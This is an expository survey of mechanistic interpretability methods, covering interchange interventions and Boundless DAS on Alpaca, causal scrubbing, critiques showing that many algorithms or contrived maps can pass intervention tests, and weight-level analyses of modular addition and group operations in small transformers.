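Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with seven billion parameters. They asked it to say yes if an item's price was between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. Prices ranged from $0.00 to $9.99. The two bounds were always between $2.50 and $7.50 apart, because the model made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. It answered 85% of these questions correctly.

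The researchers compared four algorithms, all of which would answer every question correctly:

- **Left boundary.** Check whether the price is above the lower bound, then combine the result with a check of the upper bound.
- **Both boundaries.** Check each bound separately, and say yes if both checks succeed.
- **Midpoint.** Find the midpoint between the bounds, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds.
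- **Bracket.** Store the two bounds as one interval, and say yes if the price lies inside it.

Interchange interventions can distinguish these algorithms, although behavioural tests could not. Suppose the base question has bounds of $3 and $8 and a price of $5, and the source has bounds of $4 and $9 and a price of $2. The source price is below its lower bound, so copying the result of the lower-bound check into the base changes the answer to no. Under the midpoint algorithm, the intervention copies the source's midpoint of $6.50. The base price is $1.50 away from it, which is less than half the distance between the base's bounds, so the answer stays yes. Under the bracket algorithm, the intervention copies the source's bounds, and the answer stays yes because $5 lies between $4 and $9.

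Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation matrix has about 16.8 million entries. The original version of DAS also requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates to copy. Wu and colleagues had the method learn this number instead, and called the result Boundless DAS. They searched seven of the model's 32 layers, ran each search three times and reported the best score.

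| Algorithm | Variable copied | Answer predicted in the example | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the price above the lower bound? | no | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Both boundaries | The check of either bound | no, after copying the lower-bound check | 0.85 or more | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the bounds | yes | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
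| Bracket | The interval | yes | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The random rotations are an important baseline because IIA is well above zero even when an intervention has no effect. In the equality task with random bits, copying B₁ from a random source should change the answer only half the time, so units with no effect on the output would still score 50%. The model's own mistakes usually limit how high the score can go. If Alpaca answers only 85% of ordinary questions correctly, it is unlikely to agree with a perfect algorithm much more often than that after an intervention. IIA can still exceed task accuracy when an intervention happens to put the model in a better state.

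The two boundary algorithms did about as well as these limits allow, and the other two improved only modestly on a random rotation. This is good evidence that the model uses the results of boundary checks. It doesn't favour one boundary algorithm over the other, because the first is a coarser description of the second that includes one of the checks in its final step. It also doesn't rule out algorithms the researchers didn't test.

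A powerful search can find a subspace that works only on the kind of questions used to find it. Wu and colleagues report that their alignment still held when they changed the inputs and instructions. The later finding that the boundary checks help predict Llama-3-8B-Instruct's errors on prices in unfamiliar currency formats also suggests that the algorithm applies beyond one narrow set of prompts.

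### Replacing everything that should not matter

In an interchange intervention, the researcher changes a variable that matters according to the algorithm and checks for a particular new answer. In causal scrubbing, the researcher instead changes everything that should not matter and checks how well the network still performs. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced this method in "Causal scrubbing, a method for rigorously testing interpretability hypotheses" (2022).

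A hypothesis for causal scrubbing specifies which components of the network matter and what information each of them carries. Working back from the output, the researcher overwrites each component's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those that agree with the original on that information. If a component should not matter at all, its replacement can come from any input. A common score is the share of performance that survives:

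(random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss).

Loss measures error, and the random loss is the loss the network would have if its outputs had no connection to its inputs. A score of 1 means that scrubbing did not increase the loss.

In the hand-built equality network, suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ carry only whether the first pair is the same. On the input (0, 1, 1, 0), their values are 0 and 1. The hypothesis permits replacing these with 1 and 0, the values from an input that starts with (1, 0), because that pair also differs. Neither this replacement nor any other permitted one changes the answer. If the hypothesis is instead that the network ignores the first pair, replacements for h₁ and h₂ can come from any input. With random input bits, the replacements carry the wrong value of B₁ half the time, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, which is no better than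 guessing.

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets. They first hypothesised that the network checks two conditions separately. The string must have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and, counting from the right, opening brackets must never outnumber closing ones. The string ")(" meets the first condition but not the second. Scrubbing preserved much but not all of the network's performance, so the hypothesis was incomplete or partly wrong.

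A high score is informative only if the hypothesis permits many replacements. If the hypothesis is that every component carries all the information in the input, the only permitted replacement is the original activation. Scrubbing then leaves the network's performance unchanged, even though the hypothesis doesn't explain how the network works.

### Matching the claim to the intervention

A successful test with interchange interventions meets the algorithmic standard, but only for a particular alignment map, set of inputs and tolerance, such as a minimum IIA. A poor choice of interventions can also make IIA useless as evidence about intermediate steps. For example, if the base and the source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

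Papers often describe such results in stronger terms. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* sorts claims into three levels, which come from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The paper illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests:

- An association can show that refusal is readable from a layer's activations.
- An intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
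- A counterfactual concerns a single case, such as whether a particular edit would have made the model refuse a request that it in fact answered.

The paper reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. For example, papers described activation patching results with phrases such as "the circuit", which suggests that no other circuit could produce the behaviour. The figure is rough because the researchers judged the strength of a claim partly from verbs such as "encodes", which many authors may use loosely.

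The distinction between interventions and counterfactuals matters less for neural networks than for most subjects of causal research. A researcher can rerun a network on exactly the same input with one activation changed, but cannot give the same patient two treatments at the same moment. If the edit is fully specified and the network has no randomness, the rerun shows what the network would have done on that input had the activation been different. The paper's warnings about uniqueness and new inputs are harder to address. Changing a component may be enough to change the output even though the network could work without that component by another route. The paper therefore recommends both restoring the component's value in a run that fails and disrupting it in a run that succeeds.

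The Alpaca experiments strongly support the claim that, on price questions of the tested kind, copying a certain subspace usually changes the answer as a boundary check would. They do not show which attention heads compare the digits, or how their weights do it. In the hand-built equality network, we know how the comparison works because the formulas show that h₁ and h₂ subtract each item from the other.

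Another network could compute B₁ differently. One hidden unit might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is positive only if both bits are 1, and another might compute ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is positive only if both are 0. With suitable later weights and a new alignment map, every interchange intervention on bits would give the same results as before. But if both items are 0.5, the original network treats them as the same, while both units in the new network are at 0, as they are for two different bits. As with the XOR networks, this difference would not show up in tests on exact bits.

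## When intervention tests accept the wrong algorithm

Interchange interventions rule out an algorithm if the network's outputs differ from those the algorithm predicts. If the outputs always match, the algorithm passes, but other algorithms may pass too, including some that the network doesn't use.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that pass in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is an XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each.

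They first looked for a location and then for an algorithm. They ran every possible sub-network by itself, without the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they then looked for logic gates that matched the activations of its units. On average, a sub-network had 535.8 consistent sets of gates, which makes 45,543 in all. (An overview figure in the paper gives 25 unique interpretations, presumably because it counts them differently.)

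They then worked in the other direction, starting from the two-case procedure and a version of the OR/AND procedure that uses "not both" instead of "both". They searched the groups of units that might represent each algorithm's intermediate variables and found 159 mappings with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

This may seem impossible, because the two procedures predict different outputs after the same kind of intervention. But both can pass in a single network if their variables are in different places. Here is a hand-built example with threshold units:

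| Layer | Unit | On if |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | p | A − B > 0.5 |
| First hidden layer | q | B − A > 0.5 |
| First hidden layer | r | A + B > 1.5 |
| Second hidden layer | u | p + q + r > 0.5 |
| Second hidden layer | v | r − p − q > 0.5 |
| Output | | u − v > 0.5 |

On ordinary inputs, p and q detect the two cases, u computes "A or B" and v computes "A and B". Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). Copying v changes the output from 0 to 1, as the OR/AND procedure predicts. Copying p leaves the output at 0, as the two-case procedure predicts. Both procedures' predictions also match the output for every other combination of base and source, so both algorithms have an IIA of 100%.

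The network separates the two cases in its first hidden layer and regroups them in its second, so each algorithm correctly describes a different stage. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. These two are incompatible by that definition even though both are true, so we can't tell from the totals how many of the explanations are wrong. The totals do show that a perfect score is not enough to conclude that a network runs one algorithm and no other.

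Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic gates, with two to five units in each hidden layer. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose with layer size, from 38 to 910,000 when they searched for the location first and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with the algorithm. The first pair of figures is an undercount because they skipped the largest sub-networks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a sub-network.

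Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also had multiple explanations. Its last few layers, which had only three units each, contained 3,209 working sub-networks. Any working sub-network in the earlier layers could be combined with any of these, so the whole network has either no working sub-networks or at least 3,209.

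### When the map does the computing

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to groups of whole units. Methods such as DAS also allow the alignment map to mix units, which gives an algorithm more ways to pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that meets five conditions:

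- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite strings of text.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
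- **Correct outputs.** The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose a network computes XOR, and one of its hidden layers has three units and keeps all four inputs apart. The map can give the activations for each input a new code:

| Input | Code |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (4, 4, 4) |

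Let the first entry stand for "A or B" and the second for "A and B". The third is unassigned. Each entry identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of any variable that depends on the input.

Copying "A and B" from the source (0, 0) into the base (1, 1) gives (4, 1, 4), a code that no input produces. The map can therefore translate this code back into any unused activation vector. The OR/AND procedure predicts an output of 1, so we can choose a map that sends the code to a vector from which the rest of the network outputs 1. If the second entry stands for "A and not B" instead, the two-case procedure predicts 0 for the same combination, and a different map can send the code to a vector that leads to 0.

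The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Interventions can produce only countably many new codes, while uncountably many activation vectors lead to each output, so an unused vector is always available. The network doesn't have to compute the intermediate steps, because the map already contains the algorithm's answer to every intervention.

If any map between the network and the algorithm is allowed, every algorithm that gives the right outputs would meet the algorithmic standard, and that standard would add almost nothing to the behavioural one. Geiger, Harding and Icard use a permissive notion of implementation and accept this result, because a researcher could in principle use even a contrived map to control the network's output.

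The condition about lost information matters because it can rule out an algorithm. The OR/AND network of threshold units from earlier has the same hidden activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0). No map from that layer, however complicated, can recover "A and not B", so the two-case procedure cannot align with the layer. Such clear evidence is rare in trained language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers almost surely give different inputs different activations before training, and they found no collisions in the small networks they trained.

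### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps of increasing complexity. The most complex were reversible neural networks, which transform the activations nonlinearly and can undo the transformation exactly.

One experiment used the equality task, with four numbers for each item. With linear maps, the IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs was much lower at the third layer than at earlier ones. Researchers often use such a pattern to infer where a network carries out a step, but with nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer.

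They then applied the most complex maps to a network with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. IIA exceeded 80%, compared with about 50% for an intervention with no effect. The theorem does not cover this case, because a random network does not solve the task. But the maps were trained on the algorithm's correct answers, and they could find activations that made even a random network give many of those answers.

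Another algorithm for the same task copies the first item into an intermediate variable and then computes the answer in one step. It never got far above 50% with any map. Sutter and colleagues blame the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, since the network's activations seemed to contain the first item. This algorithm also requires more of a map, because its variable holds four numbers instead of a yes or no.

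Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the maps guaranteed by the theorem were very difficult to find, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the first-item algorithm. But for the algorithms that store the result of a comparison, maps were easy enough to learn that they scored high even on a network that had learned nothing.

The results were even more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, the answer is B, and otherwise it is A.

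Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, however, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% at every size before training, when the weights were random. In the largest model, a sufficiently complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only started to master the task after about 3,000 steps.

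A further test suggests that the maps had not found the model's own representation of name order. IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the sentences used to train the map. A map that had found this representation should have worked for new names too, at least in a model that could handle them.

### Joining unrelated directions

The theorem's construction doesn't work with a linear map, such as a rotation, because a linear map can't send every mixed state to an independently chosen point. But a linear map can still give a misleading result.

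*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov et al., 2024) describes one illusion that can make an intervention test accept the wrong algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) explains that the illusion combines a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output with one that can steer the output but does not separate the inputs.

For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1, depending on some property of the input, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 on every input, but would change the answer if it were positive. Let the base state be (−1, 0) and the source state (1, 0). Copying either coordinate by itself has no effect. But a rotation can also select the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, and copying along it gives

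h′ = h_base + v(v · (h_source − h_base)) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate was 0 in both runs, but after the intervention it is 1, so the answer changes. The intervention has activated a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Someone who looked only at the output might conclude that the network uses the property to choose its answer.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction later layers ignore does not by itself make an intervention misleading. Suppose the network really does represent the property along the diagonal, with states (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and later layers read only the second coordinate. Copying along the diagonal now gives (1, 1), exactly the state the source produced. The intervention still changes the ignored coordinate, but only because that coordinate is part of the network's own representation. (Atticus Geiger was an author of both papers.)

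According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu also argues that the explanations DAS finds remain useful for predicting and manipulating a model. They think the dispute goes away once each side says what its explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for steering a model even if the model never uses it that way, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of how the model normally reaches its answers.

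Sutter and colleagues describe a broader problem with what they call parasite features, which join a direction that separates inputs to a causally unrelated direction that steers outputs. Unlike in Makelov's illusion, both directions can have real uses in the network. Their example is the absurd rule that a verb should be singular after a masculine subject and plural after a feminine one.

Suppose a language model follows normal English grammar, and we add a spare unit that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Let a state consist of this unit's value and a second value that makes the verb plural when positive. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so the verb is singular after both. If we copy the state's component along the diagonal (1, 1) from "the woman" into "the man", the state becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. Overwriting only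 the spare unit would show that it has no effect, but a map that mixes it with another direction hides this.

Sutter and colleagues prove that such features exist under fairly ordinary conditions. One direction must separate the inputs cleanly, another must control the output, and states in the same group must lie close together along the separating direction. The map magnifies differences along that direction to push the output across a boundary. If a group is too spread out, the map also magnifies differences within the group and changes answers that should stay the same. The main theorem covers invertible linear maps, and a version with stricter conditions covers rotations.

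### Verbs that follow gender and a carried one

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features in real models. Each map rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear transformation to just two coordinates.

For the gender rule, they used Pythia-1B, a language model that handles normal gender and number agreement well. They gave it sentences with a singular subject and trained a map to make the verb plural when the copied value came from a feminine subject. On held-out sentences, the interventions had strong effects in many layers, though the effects were weaker when the maps were limited to rotations. This result wouldn't mislead anyone, because the model's ordinary behaviour already shows that it doesn't follow the rule.

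The second experiment is more worrying because the algorithm it tests is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. Anyone who adds 27 and 64 on paper gets 11 from the last digits and carries a one. A benchmark for interpretability methods had included the hypothesis that the model also has a variable for the carried one, but it could not be found with rotations.

Suppose the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry. Copying the carry variable from the source should change the base answer from 91 to 81. Interventions like this worked well with the more flexible map. On this evidence alone, a researcher might have concluded that the model carries the one as people do on paper.

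Two further tests count against that conclusion. In the first, the researchers moved states to points across the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry were separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer rose or fell by 10 along the perpendicular diagonal. The original sums all lay in a region where the answer did not change. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on subject-verb agreement. There, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs, and the same direction could both separate the inputs and steer the outputs.

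In the second test, they removed the plane from the activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at an average of 99.12% (± 0.13 points over ten trials). The drop is slightly larger than for a typical random plane, but far smaller than one would expect if the model needed the plane to carry. If the last digits are random, 45% of sums need a carry, so a model that could no longer tell when to carry should get many sums wrong.

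This is good evidence that the model does not depend on the plane at that layer, but it isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The result also doesn't show that the model has no carry variable. The model may represent the carry nonlinearly or add in some other way.

The researchers also used the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than 10. In a sentiment task, they made the model treat a review as positive or negative depending on whether its topic was food or entertainment. If a method can connect almost any input property to almost any output, its success in connecting a particular pair is weak evidence that the network itself connects them.

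### Which checks catch a false match

The most common safeguard is to limit the map. Allowing only rotations rules out the lookup tables of the 2025 theorem. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues are therefore inclined to think the model represents name order linearly, but they say they cannot justify the inference formally. The linear maps' IIA sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

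Linear maps also miss nonlinear representations, and researchers disagree about how common those are. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, while Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that models encode relevant information nonlinearly. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. The same problem came up in the debate about probes, and in both cases it is sensible to report results for several levels of complexity.

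Running the same search on a network with random weights tests how much the map can do by itself. If the search scores 100% there, a score of 100% on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This control is less useful against parasite features, which can combine directions that exist only because of training. A better control for them is to test an implausible algorithm on the same trained network. If a map can make gender control the number of a verb, success with a plausible algorithm needs further support. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues adapted control tasks to interventions with a similar aim.

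Ablation exposed the carry feature, but it can miss a component's role when other components compensate for the loss. Even when performance drops, the drop alone doesn't show what the ablated component represented. The shape of the plane can also mislead, because two unrelated directions need not be orthogonal. Wu's reply also shows that a genuine representation can include a direction that later layers ignore.

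Geiger, Harding and Icard put most weight on predicting behaviour in new cases. They argue that such predictions are unlikely to succeed if the map relies on states foreign to how the network operates, because nothing would make the network put a new input into the right state. The low IIA on sentences with new names fits this argument. So does the earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that checking a model's internal steps helped predict its mistakes about prices in unfamiliar currency formats.

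The gender map also correctly predicted the effects of interventions on new sentences, but it would have been useless for predicting which verb the model chooses without an intervention. To test the carry without an intervention, one could look for sums where the separating direction gives the wrong value, such as indicating that 27 + 64 needs no carry. If the model uses that value, its answer should tend to be 81. If it still answers 91, the direction probably plays no part in the calculation. This test is harder to pass with a parasite feature because it compares the supposed variable with the model's own mistakes.

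None of these checks would distinguish between the two explanations of the hand-built XOR network with units p, q, r, u and v. Both explanations use whole units, fail on a random network, and describe states that the network uses. The remedy in this case is to make the claim more precise by saying that the network separates the two cases in its first hidden layer and computes "A or B" and "A and B" in its second.

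### Comparing two networks by degree

If many algorithms can fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a way to test this without first naming an algorithm. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can check every such network, so the method uses a sample. It makes variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task, which should leave the interpretation the same. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. If two networks work differently, a variant should resemble its original more than it resembles the other network, but if they work the same way, either could be closer.

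Each round of the test makes one comparison for each network and counts how often the variant is closer to its original. If s is the total count after n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If variants are always closer to their originals, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If this happens half the time, s/n is 1 and the score is 1.

The first test of the score used networks with known procedures. Their task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were six procedures, four that sort the list and two that count, and 100 transformers for each. All 600 had an accuracy of at least 96%. Networks with the same procedure had high scores. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against counting procedures. The score can therefore reflect partial similarity, whereas a yes-or-no test would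 give the same result for two different ways of sorting as for sorting and counting.

They also compared how GPT-2 and Pythia models work out which name completes a sentence. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits to do this. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families had unexpectedly high scores, which the researchers could not explain.

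The method still depends on some of the choices that cause problems elsewhere. Researchers must identify which components do not matter, although Méloux and colleagues found that many different sub-networks can account for the same behaviour. The method also compares activations only through linear transformations. A high score doesn't show which algorithm two networks share, so to support a claim about a stated rule, one of them would have to be already known to implement it, like the transformers in the sorting and counting experiment. Those 600 networks all came from hand-written programs, and a network that learned to sort through ordinary training might represent the same steps quite differently.

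## Mechanisms worked out from the weights of small networks

Interchange interventions show what happens when one internal value replaces another, but they don't show how the weights produce those values. In a small network, researchers can study the weights directly. They have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, where the count returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number P. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1.

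### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The model had four attention heads and an MLP with 512 units, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 4 comes after 3.

They concluded that the trained network adds numbers by combining rotations:

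1. The embedding weights turn each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves the point by a fixed angle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two inputs according to the trigonometric identities

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

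3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

Each answer has its own fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) can be weights. For inputs a and b, the network scores each answer by adding up cos(w(a + b − c)) over its frequencies w. Each cosine is 1 for the right answer and smaller for every other answer, so the right answer gets the highest score.

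To work out 3 + 5 mod 7 with the single frequency w = 2π/7, the network would place 3 at (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 at (−0.223, −0.975). The identities then give

cos(8w) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623

sin(8w) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782.

This is the point for 1, and the scores confirm it:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w(8−c)) | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

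With 113 possible answers, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 at any single frequency, so a tiny error could change the result. The trained network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6, because a wrong answer close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

### Weights, activations and ablations

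The evidence from the weights covers the first and third steps. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the embedding weights. Only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights that connect the MLP to the answers consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with a remainder less than 0.55% of the size of the whole.

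The evidence for the second step comes mainly from activations. The output weights define ten directions in the MLP's activations. Activations along these directions should represent the cosine and sine of w(a+b) for each of the five frequencies, and these functions explained 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance there. For 433 of the 512 units, a formula built from products of sines and cosines at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

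The researchers used ablations to test whether the network depends on these patterns. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they replaced the 433 units' activations with the values from their formulas, the loss rose by only 3%. When they kept only the ten directions in the MLP's output, the loss fell by half. Removing those directions and keeping the rest made the network perform worse than random guessing.

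Deleting parts of the network improved it, apparently because those parts added noise to the scores. The trigonometric account therefore describes a slightly better adder than the real network. It explains well how the network gets right answers, but not why it makes small errors.

The first and third steps come close to meeting the mechanistic standard, because we know which weights carry them out and how. The explanation of the second step is less complete. Its formulas contain products, but a ReLU unit only adds its weighted inputs and sets negative sums to zero. The formulas describe the units' outputs well but don't explain how the weights produce them.

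Knowing the mechanism also helped explain why the network was slow to generalise, a delay researchers call grokking. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. They found that the trigonometric circuit formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Accuracy rose only afterwards, as the network lost the weights that stored memorised answers.

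Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. However, researchers can use these measures only after they have identified the finished mechanism, since nobody knew which five frequencies to track until training was over. Vikrant Varma and colleagues later explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted from this that a network could lose its general solution if it trained further on a small enough dataset, and their experiments confirmed it.

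### Clock and pizza

A network can also add on a circle without multiplying anything. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its heads could only add the two inputs' vectors together. Both learned the task perfectly.

The network with normal attention behaved much like Nanda's, and Zhong and colleagues call its algorithm the clock. They call the other network's algorithm the pizza. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points:

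cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line closest to the midpoint. The areas around these lines look like pizza slices.

The direction of the line gives half the angle the network needs. To double it, the network can use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. Two ReLU units are enough to compute each absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the clock has to multiply the two inputs' coordinates, while the pizza only adds them to get its midpoint.

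For one frequency, the two algorithms score an answer c as follows:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every answer, so it doesn't change which one wins unless it is zero. But it reduces the winner's lead when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. These are the scores for four pairs that all add up to 1 modulo 7:

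| Pair | Clock's score for the answer 1 | Pizza's score for the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the networks apart. Their first measure, distance irrelevance, takes the average spread of the right answer's score among input pairs with the same a − b and divides it by the spread among all pairs. It is low if a − b largely determines the score. Their second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' vectors. If the network only uses the sum of the vectors, making the same change to either one has the same effect.

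| Measurement | Constant attention | Normal attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |

When the researchers also deleted all but one circle from the embeddings, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, with no right answers for certain differences between the inputs. Keeping three circles raised its accuracy to 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. The normal-attention network was 100% accurate with three circles.

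With a single circle, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Someone who tried only the clock formula might have taken the 75% as partial confirmation, so it helps to fit a rival formula too.

Most of this evidence concerns the scores and how they respond to the inputs, so it supports claims about which formula describes each network's scores more strongly than claims about how the weights compute them. Zhong and colleagues traced circuits in trained pizza networks, but these circuits used a more complicated approximation than |cos t| − |sin t|. The researchers therefore define the pizza algorithm by its pattern of scores, which several mechanisms can produce.

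Zhong and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. Networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of normal attention rose, although some seemed to use both, with different algorithms on different circles. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a complicated curve, and the researchers left these networks' algorithms for later study.

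At a coarser level, the clock and the pizza may be the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after dividing by 5 and by 7 identify any number from 0 to 34. In one pizza network, a group of units with k = 15 responded strongly to numbers about four apart, since 59/15 is about 3.9. An active unit in this group narrows down the input roughly as a remainder after dividing by 4 would. Groups with other frequencies narrow it down differently, and together the groups leave one answer. This description does not specify whether the network multiplies coordinates or takes midpoints, so it cannot predict which sums have low scores.

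### A dispute about shuffling cards

Modular addition is a group operation. A group is a set of elements that can be combined and undone, as subtracting 3 undoes adding 3. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S₅, because one shuffle followed by another is equivalent to a single shuffle, and any shuffle can be reversed. The order of the shuffles matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

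In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. The algorithm uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their product: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

1. The embedding weights turn the inputs into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
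2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each answer c, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the sum of the entries on its diagonal. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, as it is for the right answer.

In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric algorithm is a special case.

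The main network for S₅ had 128 hidden units and used two representations. The "sign" representation is a single number that records whether a shuffle consists of an even or odd number of swaps. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. These two accounted for almost all of the embedding weights. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the final scores, and removing the remaining variance did not increase the loss.

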